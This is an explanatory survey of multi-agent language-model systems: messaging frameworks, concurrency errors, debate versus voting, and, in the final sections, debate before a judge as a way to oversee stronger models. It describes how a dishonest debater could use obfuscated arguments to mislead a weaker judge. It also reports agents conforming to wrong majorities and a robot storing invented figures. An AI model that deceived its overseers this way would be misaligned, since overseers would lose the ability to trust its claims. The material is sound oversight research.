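3. **Delivery.** If no agent has that address yet, the runtime creates one. Issue 9 therefore gets its own agent, whose private state stays separate from that of the agent for issue 1.
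4. **Handler.** The agent has a piece of code, called a handler, for each type of message it accepts. The handler for new issues gives the report to a language model and asks what to do.
5. **Reply.** The watching program gets no answer, because AutoGen throws away replies to published messages. But if the triage agent sends a direct message to ("code_reviewer", "issue 9") and waits, it receives whatever the reviewer's handler returns.

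Microsoft's *Message and Communication* explains that if the reviewer's handler fails while the triage agent is waiting, the triage agent gets the error. If a handler fails on a published message, AutoGen only logs the error. A message published to a topic without subscribers has no recipients, so a developer who misspells the topic's name may see nothing happen.

AutoGen departs from the actor model in some ways. Its addresses are pairs of ordinary strings, a type and a key, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identity and Lifecycle*, so a program can construct one by guessing both. Having an address therefore doesn't prove permission, unlike holding a capability in E. The sender's name also needs care, because in Microsoft's examples the sender fills in a message's "source" field, and one agent uses this field to choose a handler. When the sender is an agent, the runtime separately supplies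 its ID, which is better to record in a message log.

### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft introduced a successor to AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, in October 2025. It combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library for AI applications. Microsoft released version 1.0 in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and AutoGen no longer gets new features.

According to Microsoft's migration guide, Core was too complex for most users, the chat layer was too limited for complicated behaviour, and connecting the two took extra work. Agent Framework replaces both with workflows. A workflow is a graph whose nodes are agents or ordinary functions and whose edges carry messages of specified types. Messages travel only along these edges, whereas an earlier graph feature in AutoGen broadcast every message to all the agents.

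The framework checks the types before the workflow starts, then runs the workflow in rounds. In each round, according to Microsoft's documentation, it collects the messages from the previous round, delivers them and runs all the recipients at the same time. It waits for every recipient to finish before starting the next round, so one slow agent can delay the others. A workflow can also pause until a person approves a step, or save its progress, including undelivered messages, and resume later. This design is closer to Hoare's original CSP than to the actor model because its connections are defined in advance.

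Agent Framework also changed where agents keep their memory. AutoGen's assistant agents keep their conversation history between calls. Microsoft tells developers to turn off simultaneous tool calls when a lead agent uses one of these agents as a tool, because two calls to the same agent could interfere with each other. A true actor would process the requests one at a time. Agents in the new framework start each call with no memory unless the developer supplies the earlier conversation. But its workflows also offer a store that all their parts can read and write, which brings back the problems of shared memory.

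### When a language model writes the message

Type checks can confirm that a message is text, but not what it means. A code sample in Microsoft's guide sends a draft from a reviewer to an editor if the reviewer's message contains the word "approve". A language model acting as the reviewer might write "I can't approve this until the figures are right", and the draft would still go through. Asking the model for a separate yes or no would fix this, although the model could still answer "yes" to a draft with wrong figures.

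Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat language-model agents as actors and identify three ways in which these agents violate the assumptions of older theories. An agent may respond differently to the same input. Its messages usually have roughly the expected form, but this is not guaranteed. Finally, as earlier research cited in the paper found, the meaning of messages can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error in any of them.

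In an example of drift, a customer might write that Friday would be best for a delivery but Monday is fine. The first agent reports that the customer prefers Friday. The second tells the warehouse that the delivery is for Friday, and the third pays €80 for an express van to meet the deadline. Each message is a fair summary of the one before, but the customer never asked for express delivery. A conventional program that copied "Friday or Monday" from one form to the next would not have made this mistake.

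Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *A Concurrent Modular Agent*, built the control system of a robot called ALTER3 from more than 20 modules, many of which use language models. They describe the design as a practical version of Minsky's society of mind. The modules run asynchronously, send each other text and share a database of memories. No module controls the others, and if one fails, the rest can continue.

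The robot ALTER3 talked to visitors at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale during a 14-hour experiment. A module that produces inner dialogue generated a suggestion to juggle flaming torches to keep people's attention. The module that writes the robot's autobiography recorded the suggestion and added that ALTER3 had calculated the result as "73 percent spectacle, 27 percent chaos". The figures look invented, but they were now stored in the robot's autobiographical memory. Maruyama and colleagues regard such output as a sign of an emerging personality. It did no harm in an exhibition, but a company would not want invented figures added to its accounts.

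Nechepurenko and Shuvalov want designers to be able to predict which errors a given way of organizing agents will cause. They tried five arrangements on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools and the prompt template the same. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

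Forecasts with different faults can get the same Brier score. Suppose half of a set of events happen. One team predicts 50% for every event, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Another predicts 90% for events that happen 70% of the time and 10% for events that happen 30% of the time, so it distinguishes the two kinds but is overconfident. Both teams score 0.25. A standard formula separates the two faults, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted in advance which would be worse under each arrangement. Three of their five predictions were right about the direction. No difference between two arrangements was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and the arrangements used different amounts of computation, so the method still needs a larger test.

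### Two agents, one document

An agent can act on outdated information even when every message is clear. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides each piece of an agent's work into reading, generating and writing. Generating can take minutes, during which other agents may change what the agent has read.

In the following example, two agents edit the plan for a lunch. Agent A has to add 20 guests, and agent B has to raise the price per guest from €20 to €25.

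| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | reads version 7 | | 40 guests at €20, total €800 |
| 12:00:05 | generates | reads version 7 | 40 guests at €20, total €800 |
| 12:01:00 | writes version 8 | generates | 60 guests at €20, total €1,200 |
| 12:01:05 | | writes version 9 | 40 guests at €25, total €1,000 |

The plan should now be for 60 guests at €25, a total of €1,500, but A's change to the number of guests has been lost. Khan classifies B's mistake as stale generation, because B wrote its version after another agent had changed the value B was working from. A didn't make this mistake, since nobody changed the document between its reading and its writing. Merging the two versions line by line would give 60 guests at €25 but a total of either €1,200 or €1,000, both of which are wrong.

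Agents can prevent the error by locking the document before they read it. Khan found that locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The other way is to let both agents work and check before each write. When B tries to save its version, the system rejects it because the document has changed since B read it. B then reads version 8 and tries again. This wastes work only when there is a conflict. In Khan's tests, it used about 8% more tokens on one kind of task, with no clear increase on the others. An actor that owns the document could make the same check by accepting only requests such as "replace version 7 with this text".

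The check has to cover everything the agent read, including documents it doesn't change. If B read the number of guests in one document and wrote the caterer's order in another, the order could still be wrong. Khan also tested a weaker form that skips the check when an agent writes nothing. It missed stale information in 3% of cases on one kind of task.

Like a restart, a second attempt doesn't undo emails that B has already sent. Khan therefore goes beyond stale generation and defines five levels of protection, each of which includes those before it:

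| Level | What it adds protection against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | |
| 1 | stale generation | B overwrites A's guests |
| 2 | causal cascade | An agent books rooms from a plan that its supervisor then withdraws |
| 3 | reordered tool effects | A cancellation reaches the hotel before the booking it cancels |
| 4 | phantom tools | An agent decides to use a payment tool that someone has just removed |

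Khan used a program verifier, Verus, to prove that detectors for these four errors find every case that fits the definitions and raise no false alarms. The proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models don't. The detector can show that B used an old version, but not that this changed what B did, because B might have written the same text after seeing version 8.

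In live tests, level 2 protected all 120 sessions in which a supervisor withdrew a plan. Khan tested levels 3 and 4 only on artificial sequences of events. How often these errors happen in practice is unclear. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three kinds of task, but Khan had designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce extreme results. Khan also reproduced a lost update in real software, the agent application deer-flow from the Chinese company ByteDance, using the project's own test.

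### Programs that cannot deadlock

Agents that wait for locks or replies can deadlock. Agha preferred to detect deadlocks when they happen. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, prevent them by having the designer write one program for the whole team. Their small programming language is based on message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. Their software, ZipperGen, generates each agent's program from the steps that involve that agent.

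In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. If so, the planner sends it to the reviewer, who sends comments to an orchestrator. Either way, the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and reports to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then combines what it has received.

The orchestrator can't tell by itself whether comments are coming, because only the planner knows if there will be a review. If it simply took the first message to arrive, it might take the executor's report when the next step called for the comments, and the run could not finish correctly. ZipperGen solves this by making the planner announce its decision. The orchestrator's program becomes:

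1. Wait for the planner's announcement.
2. If there is a review, wait for the reviewer's comments.
3. Wait for the executor's report.
4. Combine them.

Messages from each sender wait in a separate queue, so a report that arrives early stays there until step 3.

Deadlock is impossible because all the agents' programs come from the same ordered list of steps. The agents involved in the earliest unfinished step have completed everything before it, so they are always free to carry it out. Ann's two bank accounts deadlocked because each had a separate program that made it wait for the other. A single program for both would have had to put one request first.

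This holds whatever the models write. A model may choose between branches, but in each branch every message has a receiver programmed to accept it. The guarantee also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system runs, as long as they follow the rules of the language. Bollig and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The proof does not cover whether the plan is good. It also assumes that each call to a model returns something of the right type, here a plan and a yes or no. If a call never returns, the other agents may wait forever. If several agents must revise a diagnosis in a loop until they agree, and they never do, they will keep exchanging messages without deadlocking or reaching an answer.

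The order of steps may also be poor. In the example above, the executor doesn't wait for the reviewer, so it may carry out the plan before the person has read it. Bollig and colleagues point out that the review affects only the final summary. To prevent this, the designer has to specify that the executor waits for approval, and ZipperGen will then preserve that order. The team is also fixed when the workflow is written, whereas actors can create new actors while running.

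### Agents that have to organize themselves

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested what happens when nobody gives the agents a procedure. Each agent in a network could send messages only to its neighbours, in a fixed number of rounds, and then had to give an answer. All the agents in a network used the same language model. They had five tasks, taken from the theory of distributed computing:

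- **Colouring:** every agent joins a group, and no two neighbours may be in the same one.
- **Agreement:** all agents choose the same number, 0 or 1.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent says that it is the leader.
- **Matching:** agents pair up with neighbours until no two neighbours are both unpaired.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents choose coordinators so that every connection has a coordinator on at least one end, with no coordinator to spare.

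These are the results for four of the ten models, in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents:

| Model | Colouring | Agreement | Leader | Matching | Cover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 99% | 89% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 100% | 96% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 99% | 86% | 12% | 22% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 85% | 56% | 20% | 7% | 38% |

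Agreement was the easiest task. The agents could settle on either number, so a shared tendency to pick the same one may have helped agents with the same model. Colouring is harder because neighbours have to choose differently, but a simple rule solves it if there are enough rounds. The agents choose in alphabetical order, and each takes the first group that none of its neighbours has joined. A group is always free because the number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines, but the agents had to find such a rule and get everyone to follow it in a limited number of rounds.

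Performance fell as the networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 it solved almost nothing. Individual agents may have done better than this suggests, because one wrong answer makes the whole network fail. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of being right, a network of 16 would succeed 44% of the time and a network of 100 less than 1% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

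The transcripts help explain what went wrong. Some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Others picked one privately and never told their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. But they sometimes caught errors. In the colouring task, agents noticed when two others had chosen the same group and helped them resolve the conflict.

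## Multi-agent debate: models that revise their answers together

In multi-agent debate, all the agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, whereas the agents in AgentsNet had to coordinate different choices. Researchers hope that a model will notice its mistake when it sees the problem solved another way. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, inspired by Minsky's society of mind. Researchers also use "debate" for a contest in which two models defend opposing answers before a judge, but here the models try to reach an answer together.

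### Three agents and a chest of gems

The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. A program shows each agent the other agents' answers, including their reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The commonest answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, express step 2 as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

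g(i, t) ~ Lᵢ( q, g(i, t − 1), {g(j, t − 1) : j ≠ i} )

Here q is the question, g(i, t) is what agent i writes in round t, and Lᵢ is agent i's language model. The part in braces is what all the other agents wrote in the previous round. The sign "~" means the model samples its answer, so it might write something else if asked again. All the agents write at the same time, so each responds to answers that the others may be revising.

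In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent got this in its first answer. The other guessed by trial and error that there were 40 rubies and answered 225. After reading the first agent's solution, it corrected the rubies to 140 but mistakenly subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. In the third round it wrote that it agreed with 595. The transcript doesn't show whether it had found its error or was just deferring to the other agent.

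Du and colleagues tested three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school maths problems:

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67% | 77% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72% | 75% |
| Three agents, majority vote | 69% | 81% |
| Three agents, debate | 82% | 85% |

Debate clearly did better than voting on arithmetic, but on school maths their margins of error overlap. Debate also raised the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 64% to 71%, though Du and colleagues did not test voting on it. Sometimes every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote among the original answers could not do. But groups also agreed on wrong answers and then confidently affirmed them.

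### The missing control

Debate uses more computation than a vote among the same agents. Three agents that debate for three rounds call the model nine times, while a vote among three agents calls it three times. A comparison with an equal number of calls would match that debate against a majority vote over nine independent answers.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each attempt is right with probability 0.6, and that errors are independent. A majority vote of three attempts is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total of 64.8%. A vote of nine, which needs at least five right answers, is right 73.3% of the time. A debate that scored 70% would therefore do better than the vote of three but worse than the vote of nine.

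Voting amplifies the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. With two possible answers, if each attempt is right 40% of the time, a vote of nine is right 27% of the time. With more than two, a vote can help even when most attempts are wrong, as long as the errors are spread across different wrong answers. If the right answer has a 40% chance and three wrong ones have 20% each, a vote of three with ties broken at random is right 44.8% of the time.

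The weak point in this arithmetic is independence. Copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose that each attempt is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. One attempt still averages 60%, but voting now makes things worse:

| Questions | One answer | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
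| Half easy, half hard | 60% | 59.4% | 54.9% |

Voting improves accuracy a little on the easy questions but reduces it much more on the hard ones, where the result is almost always the common mistake.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a formula for how many independent answers a group is really worth. If N answers have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the effective number is

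N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, nine answers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. Debate has the same problem, because its agents usually begin by sampling answers from one model. The extra computation is justified only if exchanging reasoning corrects errors that further samples would repeat.

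### Debate as an urn

Choi, Zhu and Li argue in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that debate alone does not change each agent's expected accuracy. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent counts the answers it has seen, including its own, and adds each count to that answer's weight. This closely resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball, then returns it along with another of the same colour.

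Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5. All of them see all three answers. If two of the three are right, each agent's weights become 5 and 3, and its new chance of being right is 5/8. These are the possible outcomes:

| Right answers in round 1 | How often this happens | Each agent's new chance of being right |
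|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is exactly 60%. The exchange helps in some runs and hurts in others, and the two effects cancel. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

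The result concerns individual agents, and a vote can still improve on them. But in this example, a vote after the exchange is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less than the 64.8% for a vote before it, because the later answers all depend on the same first-round answers and are therefore less independent. The exchange also doubles the number of answers from three to six, while a vote among just five independent answers would be right 68.3% of the time.

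Choi and colleagues prove the result for any agent whose chance of being right equals the average across itself and the agents whose answers it receives. This condition holds if the agents are identical and all receive one another's answers. It can fail if they are connected in a chain and receive answers only from their neighbours, because they then see different answers and their beliefs diverge.

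A more important assumption is that agents only count answers. In the gem problem, the solution with 140 rubies had better reasons behind it than the one with 40, but each would add one ball to the urn. Debate should raise accuracy if models find sound arguments more convincing than unsound ones, and lower it if confident nonsense persuades them more. The proof therefore implies that debate can beat a vote only if models tend to favor sound arguments, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

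In Choi and colleagues' tests, debate mostly didn't beat a simple vote. Averaged over seven sets of questions, one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1%, while five copies scored 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with a vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The votes used five answers and the debates used at least 15. Much of the gap between voting and debate for Qwen came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the same form of debate scored 76%. On common-sense questions, that form of debate scored 86% and the vote 83%. Three copies of the much stronger GPT-4 did about equally well with either method.

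On most tasks, individual agents' accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the urn model predicts. But on formal logic, the accuracy of Qwen's agents fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth, and it seems more likely that debate made their answers worse than that the drop was due to chance.

Choi and colleagues also found that the method of extracting final answers can reverse the result. When they extracted answers from Qwen's text as Du and colleagues had, debate beat voting on school maths by 75% to 67%. When they told every agent to finish with its answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%. The earlier method had sometimes missed correct answers and marked them wrong. Some of the advantage researchers had credited to debate may therefore have come from tidier formatting in later rounds.

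If the exchange does not by itself move agents towards the right answer, a designer can try to make it do so. Choi and colleagues first prevented agents from changing right answers, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds of debate from 70.8% to 82.9%. This method requires already knowing the answers. A practical substitute, in which an agent keeps its answer if it matches the last round's majority, reached 75.2%, which was better than ordinary debate but still below the plain vote.

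### The equal-budget test on 23 models

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the equal-budget comparison on 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Most were small, because leading models already get nearly everything right on tests like these, which leaves debate little to improve. In each debate, three copies of a model answered in three rounds. The control was a majority vote of nine separate answers from the same model.

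| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent on the last three tasks, but it didn't clearly beat the vote on any of them and was clearly behind it on common sense. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as the vote. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents had to read one another's answers in every round.

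Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed level through five rounds. The agents learned something from one another, since they changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse.

When most of a team was wrong in the first round, same-model teams still ended the debate with the right answer 42.9% of the time, and mixed teams 63.7%. Extra samples can also overturn wrong majorities without debate, so these figures are not strong evidence that debate helps. In the earlier example, where errors are independent and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, adding six answers to the first three would reverse about 49% of wrong majorities. A mixed team may also include a strong model that the others outvote at first.

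A debate among a mixed team should be compared with a vote of nine answers from the same three models. On average, 80 mixed teams scored one percentage point lower than that vote. A group of weak models often did far better than its best member, but voting achieved this slightly more reliably than debate. Combining different models helped because they made different mistakes, and voting was enough to take advantage of that.

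Ferreira and colleagues found that assigning different personalities to copies of one model lowered accuracy, with the largest drop when the personalities were nearly identical. Du and colleagues had seen the opposite with GPT-3.5, whose score on exam questions rose from 71% to 74% when its copies played a professor, a doctor and a mathematician.

Full context windows nearly distorted the comparison. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and some models write very long chains of reasoning. When the transcript filled the window, agents had no room to reply and returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In the affected tests, debate at first seemed to trail voting by 1.8 points. After Ferreira and colleagues reran those tests with larger windows, the difference was 0.06. A developer who overlooks this problem can easily mistake it for a failure of reasoning.

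### Giving up right answers

Wynn and colleagues had found much less favourable results. They tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each group's votes before and after two rounds of debate. Some groups improved, such as one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas, whose accuracy on school maths rose from 88% to 93%. But every group got worse on common-sense questions, and on exam questions one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%.

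More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of the others shared it. This could be conformity or a reasonable response to evidence, since an agent that is alone against two others is usually more likely to be wrong. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, which in many cases became more common. Du and colleagues had found earlier that prompts that made agents more stubborn slowed agreement and improved the final answers.

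An agent may also change its answer just because it was asked to try again, as models often do. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these effects in *The Cost of Consensus*, using groups of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In the debates, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In one control, each agent saw only its own previous answer and a request to revise it. In another, each agent saw reasoning about unrelated problems. All three versions ended with a vote.

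| Model and task | Debate | Own answer only | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard maths | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard maths | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard exam questions | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard exam questions | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

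In all six cases, agents that worked alone did better than agents that debated, though Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen did better on the maths problems when given irrelevant reasoning than when given the other agents' attempts at the same problem.

The most striking result is on maths, where Ministral agents that held the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading the others' responses. At the end, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer to 53% of the problems, but the group chose it for only 21%. To save space, Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before showing it to the rest, which may have removed steps the others needed to check a calculation. Their study therefore tests the exchange of short summaries better than the exchange of full arguments.

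Their results also show that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. On the exam questions, an average of 90% of Qwen's agents gave the most common answer after a debate, compared with 82% when they worked alone, but the debating groups were right less often. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when agents have read one another's answers than when they have worked independently. A person reviewing the message log can allow for this by looking at the first-round answers, which the agents gave before reading one another's.

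### Disagreement that changes nothing

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports that the models studied rarely changed their answers to questions without a right answer. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 questions about political and social issues, each with a fixed list of possible answers. For each turn, Qian told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

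The tone had a large effect on what the models said about one another. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But the tone had little effect on their final choices, 92% to 97% of which were the same as their first. In the two-model debates, a model switched its choice in only about one turn in 20. In many of these cases, the other model had mildly disagreed, and the model that switched replied that it strongly agreed with the criticism.

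Qian did not measure whether the discussions improved anything, and keeping an opinion isn't a mistake. The result matters more for people who read transcripts, because a lively argument between two agents can look like a serious examination of the alternatives when the instructions produced the conflict and neither agent was likely to change its position. To find out whether a discussion affected a decision, an overseer should record each agent's choice before and after the discussion, since the tone of the messages is a poor guide.

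### Letting the minority be heard

Defenders of debate can fairly reply that most of these tests used a crude form of it, in which every agent reads every answer. If seven agents give one answer and one gives another, each agent reads the same argument repeatedly and the alternative only once. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added another language model as a filter. It selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and passes only these to the next round, in their original wording.

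In one arithmetic problem, two agents answered 117 and a third correctly answered 124. In an ordinary debate, the majority kept its wrong answer. With the filter, those two agents saw the argument for 124 without the repeated argument for 117, and the group changed its answer.

On average over six tasks, with groups of four, this method beat both ordinary debate and voting for all four small models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. With Qwen2.5-3B, for example, it scored 64.0%, compared with 61.4% for voting and 54.3% for ordinary debate. But the comparison with voting gives the filter an advantage, because the vote used only four answers, while two rounds of debate bring the total to 12, plus the filter's own work. The reported score also comes from the better of the two rounds. A vote over 12 answers might close a gap of two or three points, although the extra answers would add little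 if errors are closely correlated.

### Choosing when to debate

Debate might also be worth the extra tokens if agents used it only where it helps. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) compared a single agent with a debate in which the agents had assigned roles. On school maths, debate corrected a wrong answer for 19.1% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one for 14.0%. For the remaining two thirds, the answer was right both times or wrong both times. Debate raised accuracy from 71.3% to 76.4% but used between five and six times as many tokens. A perfect selector that started a debate only when it would correct a mistake would have reached 90.4%.

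Their selector tries to approximate this by having a single agent answer the question, argue against its own answer, and state its confidence in each side. A small program then measures 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, and decides whether to start a debate. Confidence alone was a bad guide because the models were often very sure of wrong answers. Compared with other methods, the selector cut token use by up to 92% and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%. A developer could use the same selector to decide when to take more samples, and the gains over a single agent do not show whether debate or extra sampling would be the better use of money.

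### Learning from debates

A third option is to hold the debates in advance and train a model on them, so that it doesn't have to debate again for every user. Du and colleagues suggested this in 2023. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues had three copies of a model debate each training question. A program sorted the final answers by whether they matched the majority, so nobody had to supply the correct answers. Training then made the model more likely to produce reasoning like the majority's.

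The best version of this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33% to 60% in debates and from 23% to 46% when it answered alone. Phi-4B, another small model, gained only three points on the same problems when answering alone. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so the models may partly have learned to be brief, but Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements remained without the limit. They also argue that debates make better training material than simple votes, because the model learns from reasoning that responds to other arguments.

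Training on the majority's view works only if the majority is usually right. In the earlier example, each attempt at the hard half of the questions had a 30% chance of being right, so the majority was usually wrong. On those questions, training would teach the model to make its most common mistake more consistently, and later debates would have fewer dissenters to correct it.

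## Debate before a judge as a way to oversee stronger models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest in which two models argue, usually for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. When models debate to improve their answers, by contrast, they share a goal, and a program counts the votes at the end. The contest is meant for oversight, because companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this stops working once people can't tell whether an answer is right.

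The contest has fixed rules:

1. Both models see the question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and chooses the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

After training, the model can simply answer questions without a debate.

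Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but Alice had a reason to mention them. If she had switched to Hawaii instead, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. In a cooperative debate, by contrast, models are supposed to switch to better answers. In a debate before a judge, each model reads the other's messages to find mistakes, as a sceptic in Ether does, but it also has to convince the judge.

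The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64. There are 18, but she has wrongly included the number 51. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob disputes one of these counts, and Alice divides that half again.

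| Range | Alice's total | Lower half | Upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 51 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 51 is 3 × 17. For a range of about a million numbers, the dispute would take 20 rounds. If Alice had given true counts throughout, Bob would have had to dispute one of them and would have lost.

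*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical case. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in the change returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

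A debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument. That is enough for the judge only if each side knows the other's weakest point and steers the debate towards it.

### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how far this could extend a judge's abilities. Suppose the judge is a program H whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win when

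there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns is polynomial too, perfect play gives the right answer to any yes-or-no question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge could answer only the questions in P, those solvable in polynomial time. With one model supplying evidence and no opponent, it could answer questions in NP, where a proof of "yes" is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than either.

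The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. Using it for training also requires assuming that models learn to play perfectly. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, since people are not error-free programs and no model has unlimited computing power.

### Arguments that neither side can check

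Bob won the dispute about primes because he knew the true count for every range. In 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which the debaters lack that kind of knowledge. A dishonest debater divides a claim into parts, at least one of which is false, and neither debater can find the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. Suppose Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If she keeps dividing the range he picks into four again, his chance of guessing right five times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

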